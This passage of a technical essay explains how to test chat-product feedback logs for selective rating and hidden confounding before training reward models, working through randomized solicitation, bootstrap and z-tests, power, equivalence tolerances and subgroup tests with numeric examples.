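Some people will still ignore the request, and if satisfied users answer more often than dissatisfied ones, selective rating returns. Refusal can also affect the log. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another post on OpenAI's forum, objects to unpaid testing and describes this reaction to side-by-side requests: "I simply delete the chat when this appears."

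Suppose that 50% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users answer when asked about style A. For style B, the rates are 45% and 40%. When the request includes a small reward, the rates rise to 60% and 58% for A, and to 58% in both groups for B. The table compares the results with the thumbs ratings that users volunteered.

| Ratings from | Share who rate (A, B) | Approval of A | Approval of B | Gap in log-odds |
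|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, in the log or the A/B test | 2.2%, 1.6% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 0.61 |
| Random requests | 46%, 43% | 65.2% | 57.9% | 0.31 |
| Random requests with a reward | 59%, 58% | 60.8% | 55.0% | 0.24 |
| Everyone | 100%, 100% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 0.20 |

Requesting feedback at random removes most of the error here because I chose response rates that differ less between satisfied and dissatisfied users than the volunteers' rates did.

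 In a real product, the two rates could differ by more, and the answers alone would not reveal it.

Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the team can only calculate a range for true satisfaction. Of everyone asked about style A, 30% answered and approved, 16% answered and disapproved, and 54% didn't answer, so true satisfaction with A lies between 30% and 84%. For B, the range is 25% to 82%, so the team can't tell which style is better. Even if the people who answered approved at the same rate as everyone else, more than 95% would have to answer before the team could tell from these ranges that A was ahead.

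The team can learn more by randomly choosing which users are offered a reward for answering. The two groups asked about style A are then equally satisfied with it on average. If approval is 65.2% without a reward and 60.8% with one, and the reward doesn't change anyone's opinion, then the decision to answer must depend on satisfaction.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used this method in a Norwegian survey about work during the spring 2020 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online. Each person was randomly offered either no reward for answering or a 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of a prepaid card worth about $110. About 46% answered with no reward, 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance, and 52% with a 7% or 10% chance.

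Among those who answered, 7.5% of the group without a reward had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of the high-reward group. The researchers could also estimate the rate among people who answered only because of the high reward. This calculation assumes that a reward never puts anyone off answering. If p₀ and p₁ are the answer rates without and with the reward, and m₀ and m₁ are the average answers, the average among the extra respondents is

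(p₁m₁ − p₀m₀) / (p₁ − p₀).

The result was 32%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the extra respondents differed greatly from the people who answered without payment.

Government records on everyone in the sample showed how large the bias was. Before the lockdown, respondents offered no reward earned $570 a month more than the population average, and those in the high-reward group earned $930 more. The higher answer rate made the sample less representative. Adjusting for age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial bias and sometimes increased it.

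Reminders had the opposite effect from rewards. People who answered after a reminder tended to earn less than those who answered earlier. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people see the invitation and decline, while others never see it, and that these two groups differ from respondents in opposite directions. This would explain why standard corrections failed. Two of them extended the pattern among respondents to everyone else and gave pre-lockdown employment rates of 77% and 83%, when the true rate was 57%. A model that separated the two groups came closer, but it had to assume what share of people had never seen the invitation. The researchers set this at 40% on the advice of survey staff.

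A chat product can record whether a request appeared on screen, so its team doesn't have to guess how many users were shown one. The team can also randomize reminders, which wasn't done in the Norwegian survey. The cost may be small because, as the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago points out, a team can randomize rewards using money it would have spent on them anyway.

The method has two weaknesses when the answers are ratings. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) states that rewards must affect whether people respond but not what they answer. Dutz and colleagues could check this against official records, which matched 98% of the answers about unemployment benefits, but no such record exists for satisfaction. Someone who has just received a gift from a company may also rate its product more kindly. Gratitude would raise approval, though, so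 it can't explain a fall from 65.2% to 60.8%.

The other weakness is that a reward can raise the answer rate without revealing the bias. If the reward raised the rates for style A from 50% and 40% to 60% and 48%, their ratio would not change, and approval would stay at 65.2%, still 5 points too high. So a difference between the reward groups is evidence of selective rating, but finding no difference is only weak evidence against it.

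For training a reward model, the team should look at how offering a reward changes the gap in log-odds between the styles, since a shared offset does no harm. In the table, the reward moves the gap from 0.31 to 0.24, so the offsets differ between the styles in at least one of the two groups. The team then knows that its solicited ratings are still biased in a way that a reward model would learn, but not how much bias remains among the roughly 40% who refused even with a reward.

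## Running the test for unmeasured confounding

After the experiment, the team has two estimates of how much better users like style A than style B, one from the log and one from randomized responses. Because both come from samples, they will differ a little even if the log is sound. The team can use Liu and Xie's test to judge whether the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Their paper covers treatment effects in general, uses a school experiment as its real-data example, and does not mention reward models. A team that applies the test to a feedback log therefore has to choose what to use as the treatment, the covariates and the outcome.

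### The hypothesis

Each case in Liu and Xie's setup has a treatment with two values, an outcome, and covariates, which describe the case before treatment. In the two-style example, the treatment W is 1 for a response in style A and 0 for one in style B. The outcome Y is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The covariates X are whatever the log holds from before the response, such as the prompt, the model version and the contents of memory. The solicited answers serve as the randomized trial and the log as the observational study.

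Randomizing the style makes the experimental contrast, ω_exp, equal to the average causal effect τ. The log contrast, ω_log, equals τ if unconfoundedness holds. So the null hypothesis is

H₀: ω_log = ω_exp,

and a gap that chance can't explain counts against the log.

Liu and Xie define each contrast as a raw difference in means but estimate it with weights that adjust for X. For a feedback log, the hypothesis must include the adjustment. In the ibuprofen example with the memory feature, the technical answer leads by 9 points in the raw log, although the plain one is better by 6. If the log stored the contents of memory, the team could remove all of this bias by comparing nurses with nurses, but a test on raw means would still reject the log. From here on, ω_log means the contrast after adjustment.

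The hypothesis also assumes transportability. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) state this assumption explicitly for a similar test in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, and add that every kind of person in the experiment must also appear in the observational data.

With side-by-side choices, the outcome is whether the user picked A, and the test compares one share from each source instead of a difference between two shares. In the earlier example, it would compare the 64.7% of recorded choices that A won with the 55% A would win if everyone answered.

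### Reducing free text to two values

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* defines the treatment as the prompt together with both responses. Almost no such combination occurs twice, so the paper relies on the underlying features of the texts. To test a log, a team needs one such feature with two values.

| Contrast | What the experiment randomizes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The instruction to write in style A or B | The styles may also differ in length or tone |
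| Length | Whether the user sees a longer or shorter response | Longer responses usually contain more information |
| Model version | Which of two versions answers | The result covers the whole version, not the qualities users liked |
| Reward score | Whether the user sees a high- or low-scoring response | Some users get responses the team expects to be worse |

The last contrast comes closest to what a team wants to know. The team trains a reward model on the log, generates several responses to each prompt, and randomly shows either the highest- or the lowest-scoring one. If users in the experiment like the high-scoring responses less than the log implies, the scores overstate how much users like those responses, whichever feature is responsible. The log estimate has to use ratings that the reward model never trained on, because the model will have fitted some of the noise in its training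 ratings.

The same caution applies to a team that browses its log for a suspicious style. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, warn that discovering a feature and estimating its effect on the same texts risks overfitting, and recommend splitting the sample. The team can use one part of the log to identify the friendly ending, but should calculate the log contrast from another part.

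"Style A" must also mean the same thing in the log and the experiment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, including length and agreement with the user's beliefs. If responses with friendly endings in the log also tend to be longer, the log contrast includes the effect of the extra length. An experiment that adds a friendly sentence to otherwise identical responses excludes most of that effect. The two contrasts would then differ even if the log had no confounding by users.

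One remedy is to draw the experiment's responses from the same model and instructions as the log, and to sort both sets with the same classifier. Both comparisons then measure the effect of the ending together with whatever features usually accompany it. A team that cares about the ending alone could have a language model rewrite each response with and without it, and adjust the log for length and tone. *RATE* (2024) uses rewrites of this kind to measure how one attribute affects a reward model's score, and warns that the rewriter may change other attributes too. It suggests checking for this with a second rewrite that reverses the change, which should bring back the original distribution of scores if the first rewrite changed only the ending.

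Averages over all prompts can hide differences between tasks. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of conciseness, since a summary should be more concise than creative writing. With enough ratings, it makes sense to run a length contrast separately for each type of task.

### What to adjust for

The covariates should predate the response. Liu and Xie warn about "bad controls", variables that the treatment affects, and note that these can also cause a rejection. Chat logs contain many variables that depend on the response, such as how long the user read, whether the conversation continued and whether the user copied the text. Comparing only users who kept chatting, for instance, would remove part of the friendly ending's effect and introduce a new selection bias.

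Teams often summarize text with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains what goes wrong when the embedded text contains the treatment. An embedding of the full response encodes the friendly ending, so it predicts the style almost perfectly, and no comparable responses in the other style remain. The paper proves that if R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the style from the embedding, then the share of responses with a propensity between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. For example, if a classifier can identify the style with 1% error, at most 10% of the responses have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9.

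In a chat product, the easiest solution is to embed only the prompt. A team that has to adjust for other qualities of the response can delete the words that define the style before computing the embedding, which Neubrander and colleagues call masking. They advise against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, since real confounders predict it too. For example, a user who writes "no small talk, please" will rarely get style A and would probably dislike it, so the adjustment should include that request.

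For prompts like that one, the log may hold almost no responses in style A. Armendariz and Huber (2026) also test experimental against observational data in *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies*, and they drop cases with an estimated probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. A team that trims its log this way should drop the same kinds of prompts from the experiment.

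### Weighting the ratings

Liu and Xie estimate both contrasts with inverse-propensity weights. Each rating counts in proportion to 1 divided by the probability that this user would see the style they saw:

ω̂ = [Σ WᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)] / [Σ Wᵢ / e(Xᵢ)] − [Σ (1 − Wᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))] / [Σ (1 − Wᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))].

Here e(X) is the propensity of style A. The first term is a weighted average for the people who saw A, and the second is a weighted average for the people who saw B. In the experiment, e(X) is the share of users who got A. For the log, Liu and Xie estimate it with a logistic regression that predicts the treatment from the covariates.

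In the ibuprofen example, 320 people saw the technical answer. Of these, 160 were nurses, with a propensity of 0.8, and 160 were not, with a propensity of 0.2. The nurses' ratings get a weight of 1.25 and the others' a weight of 5, so the 320 people count as 200 nurses and 800 others, the same mix as the whole population. The weighted approval is 58%. The same calculation for the plain answer gives 64%, so the contrast is −6 points, which is correct.

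If the log omits the contents of memory, everyone appears to have the same propensity of 0.32. The weights are then equal within each group, and the estimate goes back to +9 points. A randomized experiment would still give about −6, so the test has a gap of about 15 points to detect.

### The bootstrap and the z-statistic

To find out how large a gap chance could produce, Liu and Xie use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the data already collected:

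1. Draw cases at random from the log, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the log. Do the same separately for the experiment.
2. Compute both contrasts on the new samples and subtract the experimental one from the log one. If the contrast depends on a propensity model, fit that model again.
3. Repeat this B times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the B gaps. Reject H₀ if zero lies outside the range that remains.

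This gives a false alarm rate of about 5% in large samples. Liu and Xie advise making B much larger than the number of cases in the experiment, so that randomness from the resampling has little effect.

In a feedback log, the bootstrap in step 1 should draw users rather than individual ratings, and include all of a user's ratings each time it draws that user. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, used Facebook data on ads, search results and news feeds to build synthetic experiments in which the treatment had no average effect. They explain that confidence intervals are too narrow if analysts treat repeated observations of one person as independent. Accounting for users alone was often enough to get reasonable error rates.

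The z-statistic is a quicker alternative that works well with large samples:

z = (ω̂_log − ω̂_exp) / √(s²_log + s²_exp),

where each s is the standard error of one contrast, the typical size of its sampling error. If H₀ is true, z exceeds 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so the usual rule is to reject beyond that.

### The two styles, with numbers

Suppose the log holds 25,000 ratings of each style. At the volunteers' rating rates of 2.2% and 1.55%, collecting them takes about 2.7 million messages. Approval is 81.8% for A and 71.0% for B, so the log contrast is 0.109. The team then runs an experiment with solicited ratings, and we assume for simplicity that nearly everyone answers. Approval is now 60% for A and 55% for B, so the experimental contrast is 0.050. The style doesn't depend on the covariates in this example, so all the weights within a style are equal and each contrast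 is just the difference between two approval rates.

The squared standard error of a difference between two independent shares is p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B. The standard error is 0.0038 for the log and, with 2,000 answers per style, 0.0156 for the experiment. The gap of 0.0585 is 3.6 times the combined standard error of 0.0161 (z = 3.6), so the team rejects H₀. With only 200 answers per style, the combined standard error would be 0.0495 and z would be 1.2, so the team would not reject H₀ for the same gap.

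| Solicited answers per style | z for a gap of 0.0585 | Chance of rejecting H₀ | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 | 22% | 0.139 |
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | over 99% | 0.022 |

Power is the probability that the test rejects when the gap is real. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the rejection threshold plus 0.84 for the margin above it. The test misses a gap of 1.96 standard errors about half the time. For the smallest experiment in the table, that gap is 0.097, almost twice the true difference between the styles.

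Turning the rule around gives the number of answers needed per style:

n = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / [Δ²/2.8² − s²_log],

where Δ is the smallest gap the team wants to detect and p_A and p_B are the approval rates it expects in the experiment. The gap of 0.0585 requires about 1,200 answers per style, and a gap of 0.02 requires about 13,000. Below about 0.011, the denominator is negative and no experiment is large enough, because the log's own sampling error is too large. In most cases, though, the experiment is the bottleneck. With 2,000 answers per style it accounts for 94% of the combined variance, so an infinitely large log would only raise z from 3.6 to 3.7, while doubling the experiment would raise it to 5.0.

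These figures assume that every rating comes from a different user, but a few prolific raters could increase the error. Under Bakshy and Eckles's variance formula, the variance of the log contrast grows by a factor of 1 + (ν − 1)ρ if each user sees only one style. Here ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same user, and ν is the average number of ratings by the user behind a randomly chosen rating. With ν at 20 and ρ at 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and z falls from 3.6 to 3.2. The drop is small because most of the error still comes from the experiment, which admits each user only once and so is unaffected by repeat ratings.

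A coin flip chose the style, so the gap in this example comes entirely from selective rating. The test still rejects, because style is no longer independent of satisfaction among rated messages.

A reward model learns differences in log-odds, so the team should also run the test on that scale. A's lead in log-odds is 0.61 in the log and 0.20 in the experiment. The squared standard error of a log-odds is 1/(n p(1 − p)), which makes z about 6.0 with 2,000 answers per style and 2.0 with 200. With the smaller experiment, the test therefore narrowly rejects the log on log-odds, though it did not on percentage points. The two versions test different hypotheses, and the opposite disagreement is also possible. A rating offset shared by both styles doesn't harm the reward model, but it can change the gap in percentage points, and a large enough experiment would then reject the log on that scale. The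 team should choose the scale before looking at the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever version it likes.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that very large samples create the opposite problem, because tests of this kind will then reject an observational study for even negligible confounding. They instead test whether the confounding is no stronger than Γ, the largest factor by which an unrecorded variable can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. In the ibuprofen example, the odds of a technical answer are 4 for nurses and 0.47 for everyone together, so Γ would have to be at least 8.5. For each Γ, they compute the range of average effects that the observational data allow, and reject that Γ if the experimental estimate falls significantly outside the range. The smallest Γ they don't reject is a lower bound on the strength of the confounding.

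A team can get some of the same benefit by deciding in advance how large a gap it would tolerate. If it would tolerate 2 points, it subtracts 0.02 from the observed gap before dividing. With 2,000 answers per style, z is then 2.4, so the log also fails this more lenient test.

### Liu and Xie's simulations

Liu and Xie first checked how often the bootstrap test wrongly rejects H₀. They generated 1,000 pairs of datasets for each of four settings, with 100 experimental and 2,000 observational cases per pair. H₀ was true in all four settings because the hidden variable had no effect on the outcome in two of them and was unrelated to the treatment in the other two. At a nominal rate of 5%, the test rejected H₀ between 5.0% and 5.3% of the time. Its rejection rates were equally close to the nominal rates of 10% and 1%.

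However, the simulated observational data were easier to handle than a feedback log. Liu and Xie drew the treatment independently of the recorded covariates, so the propensity was the same for everyone and the weights had nothing to correct. In a real log, the propensity model has to capture how treatment depends on the covariates, and a poor model could produce a gap and make the test reject even when X contains everything needed to adjust for confounding.

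Armendariz and Huber simulated a more demanding version of the test, which compares effects at each value of the covariates and so also catches differences that cancel out on average. They used 100 covariates and a target false alarm rate of 5%. When they compared randomized sites with identical effects, the test rejected 10% of the time with 500 cases and 8% with 8,000. When the effects differed, it rejected 79% of the time with 500 cases and every time with 2,000. A team whose log has many covariates should expect somewhat more false alarms than the target rate.

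### Does a stronger confounder make the test more powerful?

Liu and Xie also derive the power of the z-test in a linear model where a hidden variable U raises the outcome by β_U per unit and is higher by δ in the treated group. The log contrast is then off by β_U δ. They find that the test's power does not depend on β_U, which is surprising because one would expect a larger β_U to produce a larger gap that is easier to detect.

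The explanation lies in what the theorem holds constant. When the log is very large, the power depends on δ/h, where

h² = [(c + δ_X)²σ_X² + δ²p_o(1 − p_o) + σ_U² + η] / [n p_r(1 − p_r)].

Here n is the number of cases in the experiment, p_r and p_o are the treated shares in the experiment and the log, and δ_X is the effect of the recorded covariate on U. σ_X² is the variance of the covariate, and σ_U² is the variance of the part of U that neither the treatment nor the covariate explains. β_U enters only through c and η, where c is β_X/β_U, the recorded covariate's effect relative to the confounder's, and η is σ_ε²/β_U², the noise variance relative to the confounder's squared effect. Liu and Xie keep c and η fixed, so doubling β_U also doubles the covariate's effect and the standard deviation of the noise. The gap and its standard error therefore both double.

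The table applies their formula to an experiment with 400 cases, half of them treated. In the third column, β_X and the noise stay at 1 while β_U changes. The other settings are δ = 0.5, δ_X = 0, half the log's cases treated, and both variances equal to 1.

| β_U | Power if other effects and noise grow with it | Power if they stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 82% | over 99% |

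When β_U = 0, there is no gap to detect, and in Liu and Xie's simulations the test rejects about 5% of the time, as it should. So the coefficient matters unless everything else scales with it.

Thumbs ratings are yes-or-no outcomes, so their variance is at most 0.25 however strong the confounder is. A team planning its experiment can therefore ignore β_U and use the size of the gap in the sample-size formula above.

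### The class-size study

Liu and Xie tried the test on real data once, using a Tennessee experiment from the 1980s that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They had first-grade scores for 4,165 pupils, 1,498 of them in small classes. They used a random 200 pupils as the experimental data. They then left out some of the remaining pupils to create an artificial observational study in which school location would be a confounder, and ran the test with location in the data and then without it.

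| School location | Experimental contrast | Observational contrast | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 25.38 | 29.64 | 4.26 | Not rejected |
| Hidden | 24.65 | 41.39 | 16.74 | Rejected |

The selection rule doesn't fit this demonstration. According to the paper, Liu and Xie kept all the regular-class pupils in urban and suburban schools, but only the small-class pupils who scored in the upper half of their group. In rural and inner-city schools, they kept all the small-class pupils but only the lower-scoring half of the regular-class ones. So the rule favors small classes within every location, because it removes either low scorers from the small classes or high scorers from the regular ones. Recording the location can't undo this, because unconfoundedness fails inside each location.

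The rule works like selective rating, where the outcome affects which cases are in the data. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, an earlier study of the same school data, also removed pupils based on their scores. It describes that step as the source of the confounding, and hiding the location as a further complication.

We can estimate the size of the distortion from the full experiment. *Experimental Estimates of the Effect of Class Size Reductions*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, finds that small classes raised first-grade scores by 29.8 points, with a residual standard deviation of 90.5. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of each half lies 0.8 standard deviations from the overall mean. The printed rule should therefore add about 70 points to the small-class effect in every location, making the observational contrast around 100 when location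 is recorded. Liu and Xie report 29.64, almost exactly the true effect. They probably ran a different rule from the one they printed, which a reader could check in their released R code.

The failure to reject H₀ means little under either rule. If they used the printed rule, H₀ was false and the test missed it. If they used a rule that selected pupils by location alone, H₀ was true, but a 200-pupil experiment could hardly have detected a violation. With about 72 pupils in small classes and 128 in regular ones, the standard error of the experimental contrast is about 13 points. For 80% power, the true gap would have to be at least 37 points, which is more than the whole effect of small classes.

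By the same arithmetic, the gap of 16.74 with location hidden is only about 1.2 standard errors, but Liu and Xie report a rejection. Adjusting for covariates can shrink the standard error, but to produce a rejection here, the covariates would have to explain more than half the variation in scores. In the textbook's kindergarten data, pupil characteristics, teacher experience and the identity of the school together explain 28%. The rejection may depend on a detail of the analysis that the paper leaves out.

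A team can run a sounder version of this exercise on its own data before trusting its code. It sets aside half of its randomized ratings as the experiment. It then builds an artificial log from the other half by discarding entries based on the answer's style and one known user trait, but not the ratings. In the ibuprofen case, it would keep 80% of the entries from nurses who saw the technical answer and 20% from nurses who saw the plain one, and reverse the percentages for everyone else. This recreates the misleading 9-point lead for the technical answer. Over many random splits, the test should reject about 5% of the time when the covariates include profession, and about as often as the power calculation predicts when profession is hidden.

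## Reading a rejection and a pass

In the two-style example, the test rejected the log because of selective rating, although the log had no unmeasured confounder. A real team would see only the gap of 0.0585 and would have to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Storing the contents of memory would repair the ibuprofen log, but not a log in which a friendly ending makes satisfied users click.

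### Tracing a rejection to its cause

| Possible cause | Follow-up check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for something the response affected, such as conversation length | Repeat the analysis with only the variables recorded before the response | The gap closes |
| Wrong propensity model | Compare the weighted averages of the recorded variables for people who saw A and people who saw B | The averages still differ |
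| Different periods | Compute the log contrast week by week | The gap is small in the weeks of the experiment |
| Different populations | Reweight the experiment to the log's mix of users | The gap closes |
| Different outcome wording | Give a random half of the experiment's users the log's wording | The two wordings produce different contrasts |
| Selective rating | Collect volunteered thumbs on randomly assigned responses | They reproduce the log contrast |
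| Unmeasured confounder | Collect the same volunteered thumbs | They agree with the solicited answers |

A team should start with the first four checks because they need no new data. In the ibuprofen example, with correct weights, nurses make up 20% of the people who saw each answer. If the weighted shares were 30% and 15%, the propensity model would be wrong. Equal shares would validate the model only for the variables in the log. A team that has stored the complete input can also rerun the language model, count how often it gives each answer, and use those frequencies instead of the propensity model's estimates.

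For the population check, suppose style A leads by 8 points among paying users and by 2 among free users. It would lead by 5 points in a sound log with equal numbers of each, but by 3.2 in an experiment with 80% free users. Reweighting the experiment to match the log's mix of account types also gives 5, but this works only if the log records the trait on which the two populations differ.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, note that a rejection alone cannot distinguish hidden confounding from a difference between populations. They consider both serious, since an effect that varies for unknown reasons may not carry over to future patients. This seems too strict for a reward model. If the model will serve the same people whose feedback was logged, and the experiment covered an unusual group, the experiment is the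 source to distrust.

Separating selective rating from confounding takes one more measurement. The team leaves some users in the experiment without a request for feedback and collects whatever thumbs they volunteer. Let ω_vol be the contrast among these volunteered thumbs. The gap then splits into two parts:

ω_log − ω_exp = (ω_log − ω_vol) + (ω_vol − ω_exp).

The first part compares the thumbs ratings users volunteer when responses are assigned as in the log with those they volunteer when responses are assigned at random. Once the populations, periods and wording match, the difference measures confounding. The second part compares two ways of collecting ratings, with responses assigned at random in both and nothing else changed, so it measures selective rating.

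In the two-style example, the three contrasts are 0.109, 0.109 and 0.050, and the whole gap falls in the second part. In the ibuprofen example, where everyone rates, the contrasts are 0.09, −0.06 and −0.06, and the whole gap falls in the first part. Volunteered thumbs ratings accumulate slowly, so even with 100,000 messages per style, the team would know the confounding part only to within about 3 points either way.

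If confounding remains the best explanation, the team should still name a suspected confounder, start recording it, and check whether the gap closes on the new entries. Trying one fix after another until the gap disappears is risky, because some fix will eventually close it by luck. It helps to write down the order of the checks beforehand and to confirm the resulting explanation on ratings that weren't used to find it.

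### What a pass can hide

The simplest reason for a pass is too little data, as with 200 solicited answers per style. More data do not help when both sources share a bias. An A/B test scored by volunteered thumbs would agree perfectly with the log on the two styles. A partly shared bias is harder to notice. If satisfied users answer requests more often than dissatisfied ones, at the rates assumed earlier for requests without a reward, the experimental contrast is 0.073 instead of 0.050. The gap between the log and the experiment then shrinks from 0.059 to 0.035, and with 2,000 answers per style z falls from 3.6 to 2.2, so the log looks more accurate than it is.

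Biases can also cancel. Suppose half of the ratings come from people who use the assistant for coding and half from people who use it for companionship. In the experiment, style A satisfies 60% of each group and style B 55%. In the log, satisfied coders click more after the friendly ending, but companionship users who dislike the ending, perhaps because it sounds like a goodbye, are especially likely to complain.

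| | Log approval (A, B) | Experiment (A, B) | Log contrast | Experimental contrast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 66%, 55% | 60%, 55% | 0.11 | 0.05 | +0.06 |
| Companionship | 54%, 55% | 60%, 55% | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Everyone | 60%, 55% | 60%, 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The test on everyone's ratings would pass this log however much data the team collected. But a reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn a different preference for each group. It would score A 0.46 above B on coding prompts and 0.04 below B on companionship prompts, when A's true advantage is 0.20 on both. With β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of writing A by 2.5 for coders and by 0.92 for companionship users, when the correct factor is 1.5 for both. Companionship users would therefore get the worse style more often than before training.

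When the team tests coders and companionship users separately, it rejects the log for both groups. With 2,000 solicited answers per style, half from each group, z is about 2.6 for coders and −2.6 for companionship users.

Two biases can cancel within the same group, as when confounding adds 6 points to A's lead and selective rating subtracts 6. Measuring ω_vol would detect this, but splitting by group would not. Such a log gives the right reward for now, but a redesign of the thumbs buttons could remove the selective rating and leave the confounding uncancelled.

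### Replacing "not significant" with a tolerance

Failing to reject is weak evidence that the log is fine. That is the null hypothesis, and a small experiment can easily fail to reject it even when it is false. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the log is accurate enough. The team sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the log and the experiment, and accepts the log only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

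In practice, the team compares the 95% interval for the gap with the range from minus the tolerance to plus the tolerance. If the interval lies entirely inside the range, the log passes. If it lies entirely outside, the log fails, and if it straddles an edge, the team doesn't know yet. A log whose true gap equals the tolerance will pass at most 2.5% of the time. (Many analysts use a 90% interval instead, which raises this to 5%.)

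| Solicited answers per style | 95% interval for the gap | Tolerance of 0.02 | Tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.039 to 0.156 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.027 to 0.090 | Fails | Passes |

The ordinary test does not reject the log in the smaller experiment, but this result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero error and a 15-point overstatement of A's lead. The same test rejects the log in the larger experiment, though the log still passes if the team accepts an error of 10 points.

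The result depends heavily on the tolerance, so the team should derive it from what the reward model will do. Errors in the reward change the odds of writing A rather than B exponentially. If the team would accept a 25% change in those odds and β is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.5 × log(1.25), or 0.11 in log-odds. In the two-style example with 2,000 answers per style, the interval for the gap in log-odds is 0.27 to 0.54. All of it is above the tolerance, so the logged feedback clearly fails.

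Passing a good log takes a lot of data. A log with no gap has at least an 80% chance of passing only if the standard error of the gap is at most the tolerance divided by 3.24. With 25,000 log ratings per style and the approval rates of the example, a tolerance of 0.05 requires about 2,200 solicited answers per style, and a tolerance of 0.02 requires about 26,000. The tolerance of 0.11 in log-odds requires about 10,000. A team that can't collect this many answers can still use a small experiment to reject a bad log, but not to certify a good one.

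### Searching for gaps within groups

A team that tests many groups separately will get false alarms unless it raises the threshold for each test, and each group has less data. Suppose the team divides the same 2,000 answers per style among ten equal groups. A gap of 0.06 in one group would give a z of about 1.2, but a standard correction for ten tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81. The team would detect the gap in that group about 5% of the time.

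Hussain and colleagues avoid choosing groups in advance. Their null hypothesis is a conditional moment restriction, which here means that the expected gap is zero for every value of the recorded variables X, and not just on average. Stripped of refinements, the calculation goes as follows. When a coin flip picks the style, the team scores each thumbs-up for A as +2, each thumbs-up for B as −2, and each thumbs-down as 0. Averaged over many similar users, these scores equal the experimental contrast for that kind of user. The team subtracts each score from the contrast that the log predicts for the same kind of user, which gives a noisy individual gap dᵢ. The test statistic is the average, over all pairs of different users, of

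dᵢ × k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) × dⱼ,

where the kernel k is a measure of similarity, near 1 for users with almost the same recorded variables and near 0 for very different ones.

This detects cancellation, for example, when k is 1 for two users in the same group and 0 for a coder paired with a companionship user. Two coders then contribute 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 on average, and two companionship users contribute (−0.06) × (−0.06), which is also 0.0036. Half of all pairs are from the same group, so the statistic is about 0.0018. If k were 1 for every pair, the mixed pairs would contribute −0.0036 each on average and bring the total to zero, as in the test on the overall average.

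The method also produces a "witness function", a similarity-weighted average of the individual gaps around any point. The log overstates A's lead for the kinds of users where this function is large and positive, and understates it where the function is large and negative.

Hussain and colleagues tried their test on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study of older women. They biased the observational data by randomly deleting some of the women who took no hormones and had none of the illnesses under study. This resembles selective rating, because the chance of staying in the data depends on both the treatment and the outcome. When they deleted 10% of these women, their test rejected the data 94% of the time, compared with 88% for a test on the overall average and 67% for a test on groups chosen beforehand. The test on the overall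 average did almost as well as theirs, probably because the deletions pushed the estimate in the same direction for everyone. Even with no deletions, the three tests rejected the data 29%, 32% and 17% of the time, so the original data may already have been biased.

In *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024) add a tolerance to this kind of test. Their null hypothesis is that the gap stays within the tolerance for every kind of person. They simulated biases in data from an email marketing campaign, with twelve groups whose biases roughly canceled. The largest bias, 60, affected 12% of the observational data. With a neural network flexible enough to fit the pattern, their test rejected tolerances up to nearly 60. With a linear model, it also wrongly rejected tolerances larger than the true bias.

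The smallest tolerance that the test does not reject is a lower bound on the worst bias in any group. In the hormone study, a bias of 0.32 would have explained away the apparent benefit to younger women near menopause. The lower bound was 0.25, so the researchers kept the study, whereas tests with no tolerance rejected it. Keeping the study does not show equivalence, because the worst bias could still exceed 0.32. A smaller trial would also tend to reduce the lower bound, making the study look safer to use.

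Both methods partly suit feedback logs, because they work best when the observational data far outnumber the experimental data, and they can handle many recorded variables at once. But both compare differences in average outcomes, which for thumbs means percentage points instead of the log-odds that a reward model learns. For reward data, it therefore makes sense to start by comparing log-odds within a few groups chosen in advance, such as coding, writing and companionship. The witness function can suggest more groups for the team to test on fresh answers.

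Certifying the log requires every group's interval to fit inside the tolerance. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a log with a bad group can pass only if that group passes its own test. Each group needs enough answers of its own, so certifying two groups takes about twice the data.

### Measuring the strength of confounding

De Bartolomeis and colleagues place a lower bound on Γ, the strength of confounding, and compare it with a critical value, the smallest Γ that could explain away the observational result. Like the Liu and Xie test, the lower bound assumes transportability.

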